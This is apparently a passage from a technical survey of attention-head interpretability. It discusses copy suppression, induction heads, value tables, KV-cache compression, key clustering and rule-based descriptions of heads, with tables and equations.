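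To measure how much of the head's effect this account covers, the paper replaced each part with a simple rule. The content rule keeps only the component of the output from each source token that points against that token's own unembedding vector. The routing rule keeps the outputs from the 5 percent of source tokens that the model most strongly predicts at the destination, and replaces the rest with averages. The paper then compared the model's predictions under each rule with its normal predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

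$$\text{effect preserved} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{rule}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}}$$

| Part replaced by a rule | Effect preserved |
|---|---|
| Routing | 95.2% |
| Content | 81.1% |
| Both | 76.9% |

The routing rule is more lenient because it keeps the head's own attention weights and outputs for the selected tokens, so its higher score doesn't show that routing is easier to summarise. The content result is strong evidence that the content part carries a token's identity, since the content rule allows the head only one direction for each token it reads. But the unembedding vectors of "love" and "loved" may overlap, so writing against one would also suppress the other. The content rule also takes the amount of suppression from the head itself, and the paper doesn't explain what determines that amount.

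L10H7 also shows how a narrow set of prompts can suggest a category that isn't there. Earlier researchers had found the head in a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name, and called it a negative name mover, so "names" would have seemed a natural category for it in a table. The restriction to names came from the task, since L10H7 also had the highest score of any head in GPT-2 small for suppressing the continuation of a repeated sequence of random tokens.

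*Copy Suppression* found evidence of similar heads in GPT-2 medium, and weaker cases in Pythia, a family of open models. It did not determine how these heads work.

Suppressing heads like L10H7 can distort a substitution test on other heads. In the paper's ablation of the three heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 small, L10H7 and a similar head in the last layer had less to suppress. Their reduced suppression accounted for 39 percent of the compensation by later heads. Replacing a copying head's values with category averages might similarly cause only a small drop in performance, because the suppressing heads would make up for part of the damage.

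### From an object to its kind

The superclass head in *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* discards most of a token's identity. The paper studies it with prompts that list three people and their possessions. In one, Michelle has a burger, Helen a papaya and Carol a cannon. The last sentence, about what Michelle owns, breaks off after "a kind of", and the model should continue with "food". This requires a head to attend from "of" to "burger" and write "food".

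The model, DCPythia-6.9B, has a modified attention mechanism that lets heads use each other's attention weights. An attribution method, which estimates how much each component contributes to a prediction, ranked head 11 of layer 16 first. This head's content part maps objects to their superclasses, but in this example its own routing gave more weight to "cannon". Heads 2 and 17 of the same layer attended to "burger", and head 11 attended to it too by using their weights.

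Head 2's content part copies, so it would promote "burger". At "of", the modified mechanism reduced its attention to that word. Both heads needed the same routing to find what Michelle owns, but Head 2's content part keeps the object's identity, while the other head's replaces it with a category. A list of categories that suits a head's routing may therefore be wrong for its content. Heads in an ordinary transformer can't borrow weights in this way, but two of them could still learn similar routing and different content.

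The only evidence for the superclass head is lists of its ten most promoted tokens and an analysis of one example, with no success rate over many objects. The lists also can't show that "burger" and "pizza" are interchangeable, because "food" could rank near the top for both even if their effects on the other 50,000 or so logits differ considerably.

### Heads that copy whole words

Content can also span more than one token. A tokenizer may split "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When a model repeats a text and is about to write this word, an ordinary induction head attends to "window" and copies it. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads that attend to "ane", where earlier layers have gathered information about the whole word. They call these concept induction heads and call the ordinary ones token induction heads.

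They identified them by patching:

1. Write a series of random tokens followed by a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax", "wing"). After a line break, repeat the random tokens and add "w".
2. Make a corrupted copy of the prompt by replacing everything before the line break with other random tokens. The model now has no earlier "waxwing" to copy.
3. Save one head's output in the original prompt at the token just before the second "w", and patch it into the same position in the corrupted prompt.
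4. Measure how much the probability of "ax" rises after "w".

A head that passed on only "w" would not help predict "ax", because "w" is already in the prompt. A rise in the probability of "ax" therefore suggests that the head passed on more of the word. To find token induction heads, Feucht and colleagues replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the very next token.

A head could also pass this test by copying any run of tokens, whether or not it formed a word. To check for this, the effect was also measured on the second of several random tokens. In all four models (Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b), the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for words.

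Few heads ranked highly on both the concept and token scores, and the two scores were uncorrelated. Concept heads clustered in the early to middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more common in late layers. In Llama-2-7b, the token score correlated with attention to the next token (0.63), and the concept score correlated with attention to the last token of a word (0.44). These attention patterns weren't fully separate, since the third-ranked token head also attended strongly to the ends of words.

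Feucht and colleagues then ablated each group. Each prompt listed ten words, then started a parallel list for the model to continue, containing their translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions or exact copies. The table summarises the results for Llama-2-7b.

| Task | Concept heads ablated | Token heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Translations, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy drops | Still works |
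| Copying random tokens | Still works | Fails |
| Copying or capitalising English words | Still works | Still works |

Ablating either group of heads damages a task that ablating the other leaves intact, so the concept heads are not simply weaker or stronger versions of the token heads. Either group is enough to copy English words. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but the effects of ablating token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9b. The separation between translation and exact copying was weaker for single-token words but still present, so word length doesn't fully explain it.

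The models' mistakes after the ablation show that the concept heads preserve most of the meaning but not the exact tokens. Without its top 32 token heads, Llama-2-7b repeated a sentence with its phrases in a different order and "comments on" in place of "comments to". Llama-3-8b, asked to copy a Python loop, wrote a one-line list comprehension instead.

The concept heads' outputs don't seem tied to one language. Feucht and colleagues saved the outputs of the top 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7b was translating a word from Spanish into Italian, then patched them into a prompt that asked for a different word to be translated from Japanese into Chinese. The model then tended to give the word from the Spanish prompt, but in Chinese. When they instead patched function vector heads, whose outputs help determine which task the model performs, the output language changed and the word's meaning stayed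 the same. The two groups overlap, since the top concept head was also the top function vector head in both Llama models.

The concept heads seem to treat "child" and its translations alike, so one could call these words a category. But such categories are very small, and a table would need a row for every meaning, making it nearly as long as the vocabulary.

A more basic problem is that the meaning isn't a property of the token the head reads. The token "ane" can end words other than "windowpane", but a vocabulary-sized content matrix has only one column for it. In later layers, a substitution test would start by replacing each vector with its token's average over many texts. That would blend all these words together and destroy what a concept head passes on, before any tokens were grouped.

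### Values looked up by token

Concept heads need context in their values, but other heads may not. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, built a model whose late layers can't use any. In their design, Bank of Values, each of the last third of layers has a table with one learned vector for every token in the vocabulary. The value at position $j$ is

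$$v_j = \gamma\, E[t_j]$$

where $t_j$ is the token at that position, $E$ is the layer's table and $\gamma$ is a learned scale for the layer. The word "cat" therefore has the same value in every text. Queries and keys still come from the residual stream, so the routing can depend on context. In an ordinary model, a token-by-token table only approximates what a late head reads, whereas here it is exact.

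The models have 135 million parameters (12 layers) or 780 million (24 layers) and were trained from scratch. The table gives their losses in bits per byte, where lower is better. Models of the same size had the same computing budget.

| How the model obtains its values | 135M | 780M |
|---|---|---|
| From the residual stream in every layer (standard) | 0.854 | 0.722 |
| First layer's values reused in every layer | 0.872 | 0.741 |
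| First layer's values reused in the last third | 0.847 | 0.718 |
| From the original embedding in the last third | 0.845 | 0.719 |
| Bank of Values in the last third | below 0.854 | 0.714 |

Removing context from the values hurt performance when done in every layer but helped slightly when done in only the last third. In the smaller model, He and colleagues added the ordinary values back to those computed from the original embedding, and the loss stayed at 0.845. Context in the late layers' values therefore added almost nothing once those layers had the token's identity.

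Bank of Values lowers the larger model's loss by about 1 percent. It raised the model's average score over 21 benchmarks from 0.260 to 0.272, while computing values from the original embedding left the score at 0.259. He and colleagues suspect that Bank of Values outperformed that version partly because it uses less compute per token, which let it train on more text with the same total compute. In a longer run on 100 billion tokens, Bank of Values did better than the standard model on 16 of the 21 benchmarks.

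Late heads in ordinary models such as GPT-2 or Llama may rely on context in their values, even if a different model can learn to do without it. The models with a value table were trained with it from the start, so their other layers could take over whatever contextual values might otherwise have done. Testing whether an ordinary model relies on context in its late values would require replacing those values with each token's average after training, then measuring the loss without training further.

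The results fit the positions of the two kinds of induction head. Concept heads lie mostly in the early to middle layers, which Bank of Values leaves unchanged, and token heads are more common in late layers. This match is only suggestive, since the two studies used different models.

The results don't favour categories either. The table has a separate row for every token, and none of the variants merges the rows of similar tokens. If "cat", "dog" and most other nouns could share a row without raising the loss, the table would become a category table. He and colleagues' experiments do not rule this out.

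### Identity, category or meaning

A swap experiment could classify content parts by the information they pass on. It would hold a head's attention fixed, replace the value at "burger" with the value at another word, and test whether the head's output changes. The table gives the expected results. If the Spanish word spans several tokens, the replacement value would come from the last one.

| What the head passes on | Examples | "burger" replaced by "pizza" | "burger" replaced by "hamburguesa" |
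|---|---|---|---|
| Token identity | Token induction heads, L10H7 | Changes | Changes |
| Category | Superclass head, plurality heads | Stays similar | Stays similar |
| Word meaning | Concept induction heads | Changes | Stays similar |

The evidence that heads pass on a token's identity is the broadest, covering most heads in a small model and one head's behaviour across ordinary text. There is causal evidence for concept heads in several large models. Heads that pass on a category have the least evidence, though a category table would suit them best. None of these studies counts how many heads of each kind a large model contains.

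A short rule such as "promote the token read" can describe token identity, but a category table can capture only a fraction $k/V$ of an exact diagonal. The rhyme head combines this kind of content with routing by sound, so one head may need a table for its routing and a rule for its content.

Many content parts may mix token identity with category. Elhage and colleagues noticed that copying heads raise the token they read and, to a lesser extent, similar tokens. A category table with a bonus $\beta$ for identical tokens could describe both this kind of content and routing. If $\beta$ is 2.5 and the table entry for two animals is 0.5, reading "cat" raises "cat" by 3 and "dog" by 0.5. A negative $\beta$ would describe a head like L10H7. The rule assumes the bonus is about the same size for every token. Rank-based results such as the 84.70 percent figure can't confirm this, because they depend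 only on the order of the logits.

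## Which part loses less when it is compressed?

A language model writes one token at a time, and at every step each head uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens. These don't change once computed, so the software stores them in a key-value cache, which grows with the text. Phi-4-14B, a Microsoft model, has 40 layers with 10 key-value heads each, and four query heads share each key-value head. With 128 numbers per vector, its cache takes about 205 kilobytes per token, or 6.25 GiB for a text of 32,768 tokens.

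Engineers try to save space by storing approximate keys and values. A head's keys affect only its routing and its values affect only its content, so compressing each in turn while leaving the other exact lets us measure which part loses less.

### Rebuilding heads from other heads

*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that stores the keys and values of only half the heads and reconstructs the rest. It predicts each missing head's vector for a token from the vectors of up to five other heads for the same token, using a matrix fitted by least squares on calibration text. In Llama 3.1-8B, five heads predicted 76 percent of the variance in another head's keys on average. A single head predicted about half the variance in the trained model but less than 5 percent in an untrained copy, so this redundancy is learned.

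Rebuilding half the keys lowered Llama's average accuracy on six maths tests from 36.77 to 34.80 percent, a drop of 1.97 points. Rebuilding half the values lowered it by 4.30 points, and rebuilding both lowered it by 6.73. The paper concludes that keys are safer to rebuild, but its results for other subjects are mixed. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the knowledge tests cover computer science, law, health and psychology.

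| Test | Calibration text | Original | Half the keys rebuilt | Half the values rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (six tests) | Maths | 36.77 | 34.80 | 32.47 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | Maths | 58.35 | 51.82 | 42.68 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | Code | 58.35 | 45.73 | 49.39 |
| Knowledge (four tests) | Maths | 41.68 | 40.60 | 37.25 |
| Knowledge (four tests) | Code | 41.68 | 40.52 | 35.91 |
| Knowledge (four tests) | Psychology | 41.68 | 40.00 | 41.16 |

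With code as the calibration text, rebuilding values damaged coding less than rebuilding keys did, but the gap was only six of HumanEval's 164 problems. With psychology as the calibration text, rebuilt values scored higher than rebuilt keys on all four knowledge tests. The more consistent difference is that keys depend less on the choice of calibration text. Across the three choices, accuracy on the knowledge tests varied by 0.6 points with rebuilt keys and 5.3 points with rebuilt values.

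Two heads with predictable keys don't necessarily attend to the same tokens. If the second head's key is always $k' = Ck$, where $k$ is the first head's key and $C$ is a fixed matrix, then its score is

$$q'^T k' = q'^T C k = (C^T q')^T k$$

The second head therefore acts like a new query applied to the first head's keys. Both heads can use the same description of each token but respond to different parts of it. During the training of OLMo-2, an open model with published checkpoints, the overlap between the key spaces of heads in the same layer grew fastest, while the value spaces stayed nearly orthogonal. So heads in that model seem to share much of the information they use for routing but little of the content.

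### How many directions keys and values use

A different measurement is the number of directions the cached vectors occupy. *Tensor Decomposition of Transformer Key-Value Caches* (Krishnan and Schulz, 2026) studied Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-13B on passages of 1,024 tokens. A layer's keys form a block of numbers with three axes: heads, tokens and the coordinates of each vector. Tucker decomposition approximates this block with a smaller one and a set of basis vectors for each axis. The rank along an axis is the number of basis vectors in its set.

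With half the storage, the relative error in Mistral was 8.7 percent for keys and 27.9 percent for values. In LLaMA it was 8.9 and 23.2 percent. Krishnan and Schulz also tried three other decompositions and several storage levels, and the median ratio of value error to key error was about 2.4. For one layer of Mistral, they give the rank needed to reach a particular error:

| Axis | Allowed error | Keys | Values |
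|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (1,024) | 10% | 225 | 576 |
| Tokens (1,024) | 20% | 89 | 382 |
| Coordinates (128) | 10% | 100 | 126 |
| Coordinates (128) | 20% | 69 | 118 |

Krishnan and Schulz report that values need roughly twice the rank of keys along the token axis. The gap is smaller along the coordinate axis, where keys still need 100 of 128 directions for an error of 10 percent. So keys compress better than values, but they still need far more than a handful of directions.

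The head axis hardly compresses, since removing even one of its eight directions in Mistral causes an error of about 28 percent. This is consistent with the finding that heads can predict each other. A low rank along the head axis would require some heads to be weighted sums of others, coordinate by coordinate, whereas the prediction method can first rearrange the coordinates with a matrix.

These figures are for keys before the rotary position embedding is applied. Applying it raised the error for keys by 41 to 64 percent at the same storage, because it rotates keys at different positions by different angles. A head uses the rotated keys, which also encode position, so keys lose some of their advantage.

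### Weighting the error by use

A small error in the keys can have a large effect on routing, or none, because the scores depend only on products of queries and keys, and many different keys give the same products. Maurya, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment*, point out that this is a problem when merging several fine-tuned versions of a model. Two versions can produce the same scores from different query and key matrices, and averaging the query matrices and the key matrices separately can change those scores.

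The same freedom affects measurements of rank. Suppose keys have two coordinates that contribute equally to their squared length. If we multiply the first coordinate of every key by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every query by 10, all scores stay the same. But the first coordinate now accounts for 100/101, or 99 percent, of the keys' squared length, so one direction appears to be enough to describe the keys. (Rotary embeddings restrict such changes, since the two coordinates that rotate together must be scaled together.) Values can be rescaled in the same way, because the output matrix $W_O$ can undo the change.

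Abdali, Ko and Cameron (2026), in *AttSVD*, weight the errors by how attention uses the vectors. For each prompt and head, they choose low-rank approximations $k'_j$ and $v'_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i,j} \left(q_i^T (k_j - k'_j)\right)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j a_j \,\|v_j - v'_j\|^2$$

where $a_j$ is the total attention that token $j$ receives. An error in a key counts only if it changes a score, and an error in a value counts more if the head attends strongly to that token. They then keep enough directions to preserve 99.7 percent of the weighted squared length. In Phi-4-14B this took about 65 of 128 directions for keys and 127 for values. These keys already include the rotation, so the gap is not limited to keys without position. With these ranks the cache shrank to 75 percent of its size, and the average score on LongBench, a set of tests with long texts, was 36.5 instead of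 36.7.

This confirmation is weaker than it appears, because the two weightings are not equivalent. The key weighting depends on which directions the queries read, while the value weighting depends only on which tokens receive attention. A value direction that $W_O$ shrinks almost to zero therefore counts as much as any other, and values might need fewer than 127 directions if the error were measured after $W_O$.

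The figure for keys may also be too low. Any component that all keys share adds the same amount to every score in a row, so softmax cancels it, but it still counts towards the squared length. If, say, 90 percent of the weighted squared length were shared, the rule could lose 3 percent of the remainder, the only part that affects attention. In one head of SmolLM2-135M, a small open model, a single direction held about 67 percent of the total for keys and 36 percent for values. If the component along that direction is largely the same for all keys, it has little effect on which keys receive attention.

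Models don't need all 127 value directions to perform well on tasks either. When Abdali and colleagues kept 64 directions for both keys and values, the LongBench average fell by only 0.7 points in Phi-4-14B and stayed at 51.8 in Qwen3-8B. Keeping 64 directions without the weighting lowered the averages much more, to 31.0 and 43.3. The choice of directions therefore strongly affects performance, and a threshold on squared length can greatly overstate how many the model needs.

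### Selecting a token and carrying its content

Krishnan and Schulz suggest that keys compress better because they only have to determine which tokens receive attention, while values need more directions to preserve their content when the head averages them with arbitrary attention weights. In support, they note that Mistral's key matrices concentrate on fewer directions than its value matrices. This shows that the difference is present in the model's weights, but it doesn't test their explanation, because we would expect to find a difference there whatever the cause.

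Selecting one token from many takes very few dimensions in principle. If 1,000 keys are spaced evenly around a circle and each query points in the same direction as its target key, the target always gets the highest score, so two dimensions are enough. But the margin is tiny. The target key scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.99998, so we would have to multiply the scores by more than 100,000 to give the target ten times the attention of a neighbour. Extra dimensions provide a larger margin.

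Averaging requires more dimensions. If the value of "dog" lies halfway between those of "cat" and "horse", then splitting attention evenly between "cat" and "horse" writes the same vector as attending only to "dog". The values need at least $n - 1$ dimensions for every set of weights over $n$ tokens to produce a different vector, so 128 dimensions are enough for at most 129 tokens.

Real models process much longer texts, so their values can't preserve every mixture. The values only have to work for the mixtures that occur. A head that places nearly all its attention on one token hardly mixes anything, and its output only has to make the right next token rank highest, which is again a problem of selection. The explanation therefore predicts that values compress about as well as keys in heads with concentrated attention, and worse in heads that spread their attention. Comparing the two kinds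 of head within one model would test this prediction.

Some models are designed with small keys and full-sized values. *DimPO* (Lanz, Cui and Parthasarathi, 2026) instead trains a matrix for each layer of an existing model to map that layer's queries and keys to fewer dimensions, and leaves the values unchanged. When the width of queries and keys was halved in up to half of Llama 3.1-8B's layers, starting from the last, the model kept about 95 percent of its original score on RULER, a retrieval test, with texts of about 4,000 tokens.

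They also measured how far the reduced attention patterns were from the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where lower is better:

| How the directions were chosen | 64 dimensions | 8 dimensions | 1 dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest variance | 3.10 | 7.15 | 6.45 |
| Trained to match the attention pattern | 0.26 | 1.18 | 2.39 |
| Trained mainly to rank the keys correctly | 0.57 | 1.32 | 2.31 |

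A single trained dimension reproduced the patterns better than the 64 directions of greatest variance, which is further evidence that variance is a poor guide to which directions matter for routing. Training for ranking matched the patterns less closely at 64 dimensions but gave better results on tasks, particularly when Lanz and colleagues reduced more than half the layers. This fits the idea that keys mainly have to put the right tokens first.

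Su (2026), in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, tried small keys in models trained from scratch, though for attention over layers rather than tokens. In these models, each layer receives a weighted average of earlier layers' outputs instead of their plain sum. The key for each output consists of its last few coordinates, while the average uses the whole output. Reducing the keys from full width to a quarter of it lowered the final loss from 2.800 to 2.780 in a model with one billion parameters, and from 2.738 to 2.706 in one with four billion. But Su grouped the outputs into eight blocks, so the keys had to distinguish only about nine sources, whereas a head that reads a long text chooses among thousands of tokens.

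Both designs show that routing can work with small keys. They don't show that content needs large values, because neither design makes the values smaller.

The number of directions routing needs also depends on how many kinds of selection a head has to make, so a head that needs few for one task may need many more for several. Maurya and colleagues merge the complete routing matrices $W_{QK}$ of several fine-tuned models, and likewise the content matrices $W_{OV}$, before splitting each result back into two factors. Each original matrix has rank at most equal to the head dimension, but the models may use different directions, so eight routing matrices of rank 64 can add up to one of rank 512. The same is true of content matrices, so this argument favours neither part. Allowing the merged heads a somewhat higher rank than the originals improved performance.

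### Clusters of keys

Keys that use few directions need not fall into groups, and Abdali and colleagues describe their own directions as "not named concepts". Clustering searches for groups directly. Kobayashi, Yamaguchi and Tokui (2026), in *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention*, use it to speed up attention in long texts:

1. For each prompt, layer and key-value head, they scale the keys to length 1 and group them with k-means, an algorithm that finds a chosen number of central vectors and assigns each key to the nearest one.
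2. They compare each query with the central vectors and select the best-matching clusters until these contain about a sixteenth of the prompt's tokens.
3. They compute ordinary attention over the original keys and values in those clusters, together with recent tokens.

The number of clusters is the prompt length divided by 2,048, so a 512K-token prompt has 256 clusters, and each query reads about 16 of them. Kobayashi and colleagues tested the method on two Qwen3.5 models without retraining them. RULER-5 is the average score, in percent, on five RULER tasks. MRCR is a retrieval test with eight hidden targets, scored from 0 to 1.

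| Test | 35B, full attention | 35B, clusters | 4B, full attention | 4B, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER-5, 512K tokens | 84.4 | 84.2 | 82.8 | 81.8 |
| RULER-5, 1M tokens | 73.2 | 73.9 | 63.2 | 55.2 |
| MRCR, 512K tokens | 0.564 | 0.504 | 0.412 | 0.399 |

At 512K tokens, the clusters preserve almost all of the accuracy on RULER-5, so the keys contain enough group structure for the method to rule out most of a text in advance. However, only a quarter of the layers in these models use full attention, and the method leaves the others unchanged.

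In one cluster, the keys nearest the centre belong to words about the environment, such as those in passages on shrinking habitats and biodiversity, tens of thousands of tokens apart. Their cosine similarity with the centre is about 0.94. The cluster also includes keys from passages about Arabic numerals and croissants, with a similarity of about 0.68, so "environment" would describe only the keys near the centre well. In another cluster, the central keys belong to the first digits of long random identifiers.

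The second cluster also shows why the accuracy figures don't support a category table. The test requires retrieving the value stored under a particular identifier. Choosing the cluster narrows the search to tokens that begin identifiers, but the head then needs the original keys to find the right one. A category table would give every token in the cluster the same score. The 4B model lost accuracy mainly on tasks that involve many such identifiers. A substitution test that uses the cluster centres as keys would measure how much a category table loses.

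K-means also produces clusters whether or not the data contain any. If the keys were spread evenly around a circle, the algorithm would cut the circle into arcs and put neighbouring keys on either side of a cut in different clusters. This division could still speed up attention, because a query pointing at one arc rarely attends strongly to tokens on the opposite side. Good retrieval therefore shows that nearby keys tend to match the same queries, but not that the keys fall into separate categories.

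Even well-separated clusters would describe positions in one prompt, whereas the categories in a table divide the vocabulary. The key for "bank" depends on the words before it, so two occurrences in the same text can fall into different clusters. Kobayashi and colleagues also compute separate clusters for each layer and key-value head, and recompute them for every prompt. However, they found that centres computed from the first 64K tokens worked about as well for the rest of the prompt, so the clusters are somewhat stable within a text.

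The same clustering could also help show whether the clusters are stable across texts. A researcher could run it on many prompts and count how often two tokens, such as "habitats" and "ecosystems", share a cluster in a particular head. Tokens that nearly always share one would be candidates for a vocabulary category, and the substitution test could then show whether they are interchangeable for that head.

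## Can attention patterns be replaced by written rules?

A category table is one way to write down what a head does. A program is another, and it can contain rules such as "attend to the previous token" or "attend to the last copy of this word", which don't fit in a table over token categories. Researchers have extracted written rules from several kinds of model, and these rules differ in what they refer to and how much of a head they cover.

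| Approach | The rules refer to | Part of the head covered |
|---|---|---|
| Python programs for attention patterns | Positions, words, parts of speech | Routing |
| Rules for the features a head writes | Pairs of features, close to single tokens in the first layer | Routing and content |
| Decompiling small models | Positions, exact tokens, numerical order | Routing and content, plus the MLPs |
| A model designed for extraction | Distance and the size of numbers | Routing (the content part can only copy) |
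| Models with few nonzero weights | Small sets of tokens, counts, context | Routing and content |
| Conditions for single weights | Mostly the current token | Neither, since the weights come from MLPs |

### Python programs for attention patterns

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write a program for each of the 1,664 heads in BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B.

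1. They ran each model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and recorded the attention patterns.
2. For each head, they listed the strongest 2.5 percent of attention weights as pairs of tokens and gave the list to Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote a Python function to predict the pattern from the text.
3. They showed Claude the function's best and worst predictions and asked for one revision, then kept whichever version did better on new stories.
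4. They tried all the programs for a model on each of its heads and assigned each head the one that fitted best.

The programs see only the text and none of the model's internal vectors. They can call software that labels parts of speech and grammatical relations, so a rule can treat "run" as a noun in one sentence and a verb in another, which a fixed map from tokens to categories can't do. Here is an invented program in the format that Hayes and colleagues required:

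```python
def predict_attention_map(sentence):
    tokens = gpt2_tokenize(sentence)
    n = len(tokens)
    A = np.zeros((n, n))
    for i in range(n):
        A[i, 0] = 0.8                  # a position: the first token
        for j in range(i):
            if tokens[j] in {",", "."}:
                A[i, j] += 0.2         # a category: punctuation
    return tokens, make_row_stochastic(A)
```

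The last line rescales each row to sum to one. In "Lily ran, then fell", the program predicts that "fell" gives 0.8 of its attention to "Lily" and 0.2 to the comma.

Hayes and colleagues scored a predicted pattern $\hat{A}$ against the real pattern $A$ by their overlap, also known as intersection over union:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

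The median overlap on TinyStories reached 70 percent. Because each row of an attention pattern sums to one, two patterns that share a fraction $m$ of their attention score $m/(2-m)$. A score of 70 percent therefore means that about 82 percent of the program's attention matches the head's.

The average scores are less certain, because the main text gives 69 percent for GPT-2 and 74 percent for TinyLlama, but an appendix gives 61 and 67 percent. Llama-3B averaged 79 percent according to the main text. BERT, in which tokens can also attend to later ones, did much worse than the other three models.

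The program Claude wrote for a head was rarely the best one for it. In GPT-2, 95.8 percent of heads did better with a program written for another head, and in TinyLlama 99.9 percent did. According to the appendix, switching programs raised TinyLlama's average from 28 to 67 percent. So the good scores come largely from programs general enough to suit many heads, and aren't evidence that Claude identified what was particular to each head.

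### What overlap and perplexity measure

A large share of the best programs for GPT-2 attend mainly to the first token. That token is often an attention sink, which can inflate the overlap. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token and 0.2 to the one word it needs. A program that always attends to the first token then scores 0.8/1.2, or 67 percent, even though it gives that word no attention.

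Low overlap can also be harmless. If a text contains "the" twice and both occurrences have nearly the same value vector, picking the wrong one adds nothing to the program's overlap score but hardly changes the head's output.

Hayes and colleagues therefore also ran the models with a head's attention pattern replaced by the program's prediction, leaving the head's value and output matrices unchanged. This is the routing half of the substitution test, with a program instead of a table. The original content part still determines what the head writes, so a good result can't show that the content part is simple.

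Hayes and colleagues replaced heads with programs, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap. With 25 percent of heads replaced, perplexity on TinyStories rose by an average of as little as 16 percent. Removing the same heads hurt GPT-2 and Llama-3B more than replacing them at every level tested, so the programs preserved something useful in those models. In TinyLlama, replacement and removal showed no visible difference until about a quarter of the heads were gone. The researchers take this as evidence that the first heads replaced were mostly attention sinks.

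Inserting a program of the wrong type was far worse than removing the head. Replacing only 5 to 10 percent of heads this way raised perplexity by more than 1,000 percent. A misdirected head adds content from the wrong positions, whereas a removed head adds nothing. The result shows that the models are sensitive to where these heads attend, but wrong-type programs are a weak baseline that a program of the right type can easily beat. The types were also not cleanly separate, since their average patterns failed the paper's own test of distinctness.

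The models also answered questions from six benchmarks about science, everyday situations and causes. Replacing 30 to 40 percent of heads did not significantly lower accuracy. But removing the heads instead gave nearly the same accuracy until about half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Each benchmark had only 200 questions, so an accuracy near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and small differences would be hard to detect.

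Perplexity can also barely change when a model loses a rare skill. Suppose a head makes the right token ten times as likely at one position in a thousand and has no effect elsewhere. Losing this effect multiplies perplexity by $10^{0.001}$, a rise of 0.23 percent. Such a loss is more likely to be missed when the test text is simple stories, which may seldom require some of the things a head can do.

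Neither measure shows how much the routing depends on token categories. Hayes and colleagues had a language model sort the programs into six types, and found that first-token programs were most common in GPT-2's early layers and syntactic ones more common in the middle layers. A more direct test would compare the best programs with versions restricted to a category table, then with versions that can use only positions. If the category-table version did as well as the full program, describing that head would not require the extra freedom of Python.

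### Rules for what a head writes

A rule that includes the content part has to predict the head's output as well as its attention. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025). They trained a sparse autoencoder on each head's output to get a set of output features, and used existing autoencoders to split the head's input into features.

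Let $d_q$ be the direction of an input feature at the destination, $d_k$ the direction of an input feature at the source, and $u$ the direction that detects an output feature. The attention score of the input pair is $d_q^T\, W_{QK}\, d_k$, the same kind of term that Luger and colleagues used for the rhyme head. The value score, $u^T W_V\, d_k$, describes the content part.

If both are high, the head attends from $q$ to $k$ and reading $k$ activates the output feature. Friedman and colleagues write this as a skip-gram rule of the form "If … then". In the first layer, the features in a rule can be translated into tokens.

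With 24,576 input features, there are about 600 million possible pairs of source and destination features. For each output feature, the researchers took the 100 source features with the highest value scores and paired each with the 100 destination features that had the highest attention scores for it. They ranked these 10,000 pairs either by multiplying the two scores or by estimating from sample texts how much each pair affected the output feature. Using fewer rules, the second method found more of the cases where the output feature was active, but it also raised more false alarms.

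Around 100 skip-gram rules described most output features well. The fit was worse in higher layers, which also needed more rules. The test was fairly easy because the rules only had to predict whether a feature was active, and the examples mixed the texts that activated it most strongly with random texts that didn't activate it at all. A harder test would include texts that resemble the strong examples but leave the feature inactive, which a random sample rarely contains.

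One first-layer feature looks like a category. It is active in texts about cars, and its strongest rules have "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck" as source tokens. With "sober" as the destination token, their attention scores are 0.141, 0.126 and 0.118, and their value scores are 0.145, 0.139 and 0.096. Treating the three words as one category would lose little information about routing but somewhat more about content, because "truck" has a lower value score. This case can't show that heads generally use the same groups for routing and content, because the method selects source features that score highly on both. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the features that attract attention may differ from those that determine the output.

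Skip-gram rules fail when other tokens compete for attention. Another feature is active at the "com" that ends a web address, mainly because the head attends to "://". If the address contains "twitter", the head attends more to that token than to "://", and attending to it doesn't activate the feature. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule, in which "://" followed by "com" activates the feature unless "twitter" also occurs.

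The effect follows from softmax. As an invented example, let "://" have a score of 2 and "twitter" a score of 3, and ignore all other tokens. Without "twitter", all the attention goes to "://". With one "twitter", "://" keeps

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^3} = 0.27$$

of the attention. A second "twitter" lowers this to 0.16, while a second "://" beside a single "twitter" raises the combined share of the two copies to 0.42. The output then depends on how often each token occurs, which is the idea behind the paper's third type, the counting rule. One first-layer feature, for example, tends to respond more strongly when "games" occurs several times.

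Absence rules are common. Friedman and colleagues found a competing feature for more than a quarter of the features in the first layer (more than a third, according to their introduction), and for a larger share in later layers. The competitor also appeared in 5 to 25 percent of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule. When they inserted one to four copies of a competing token at the start of a text, each copy weakened the output feature further.

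A list of skip-gram rules needs extra rules for these cases, but a category table doesn't, because the head still applies softmax to the scores in the table. The competition occurs automatically as long as "twitter" and "://" are in different categories. The list would also have about 200,000 rules per head if all 2,048 output features in the head's autoencoder needed 100 rules each. Each rule is easy to read, but the full list is no easier to hold in mind than a large matrix.

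### Decompiling a model into RASP

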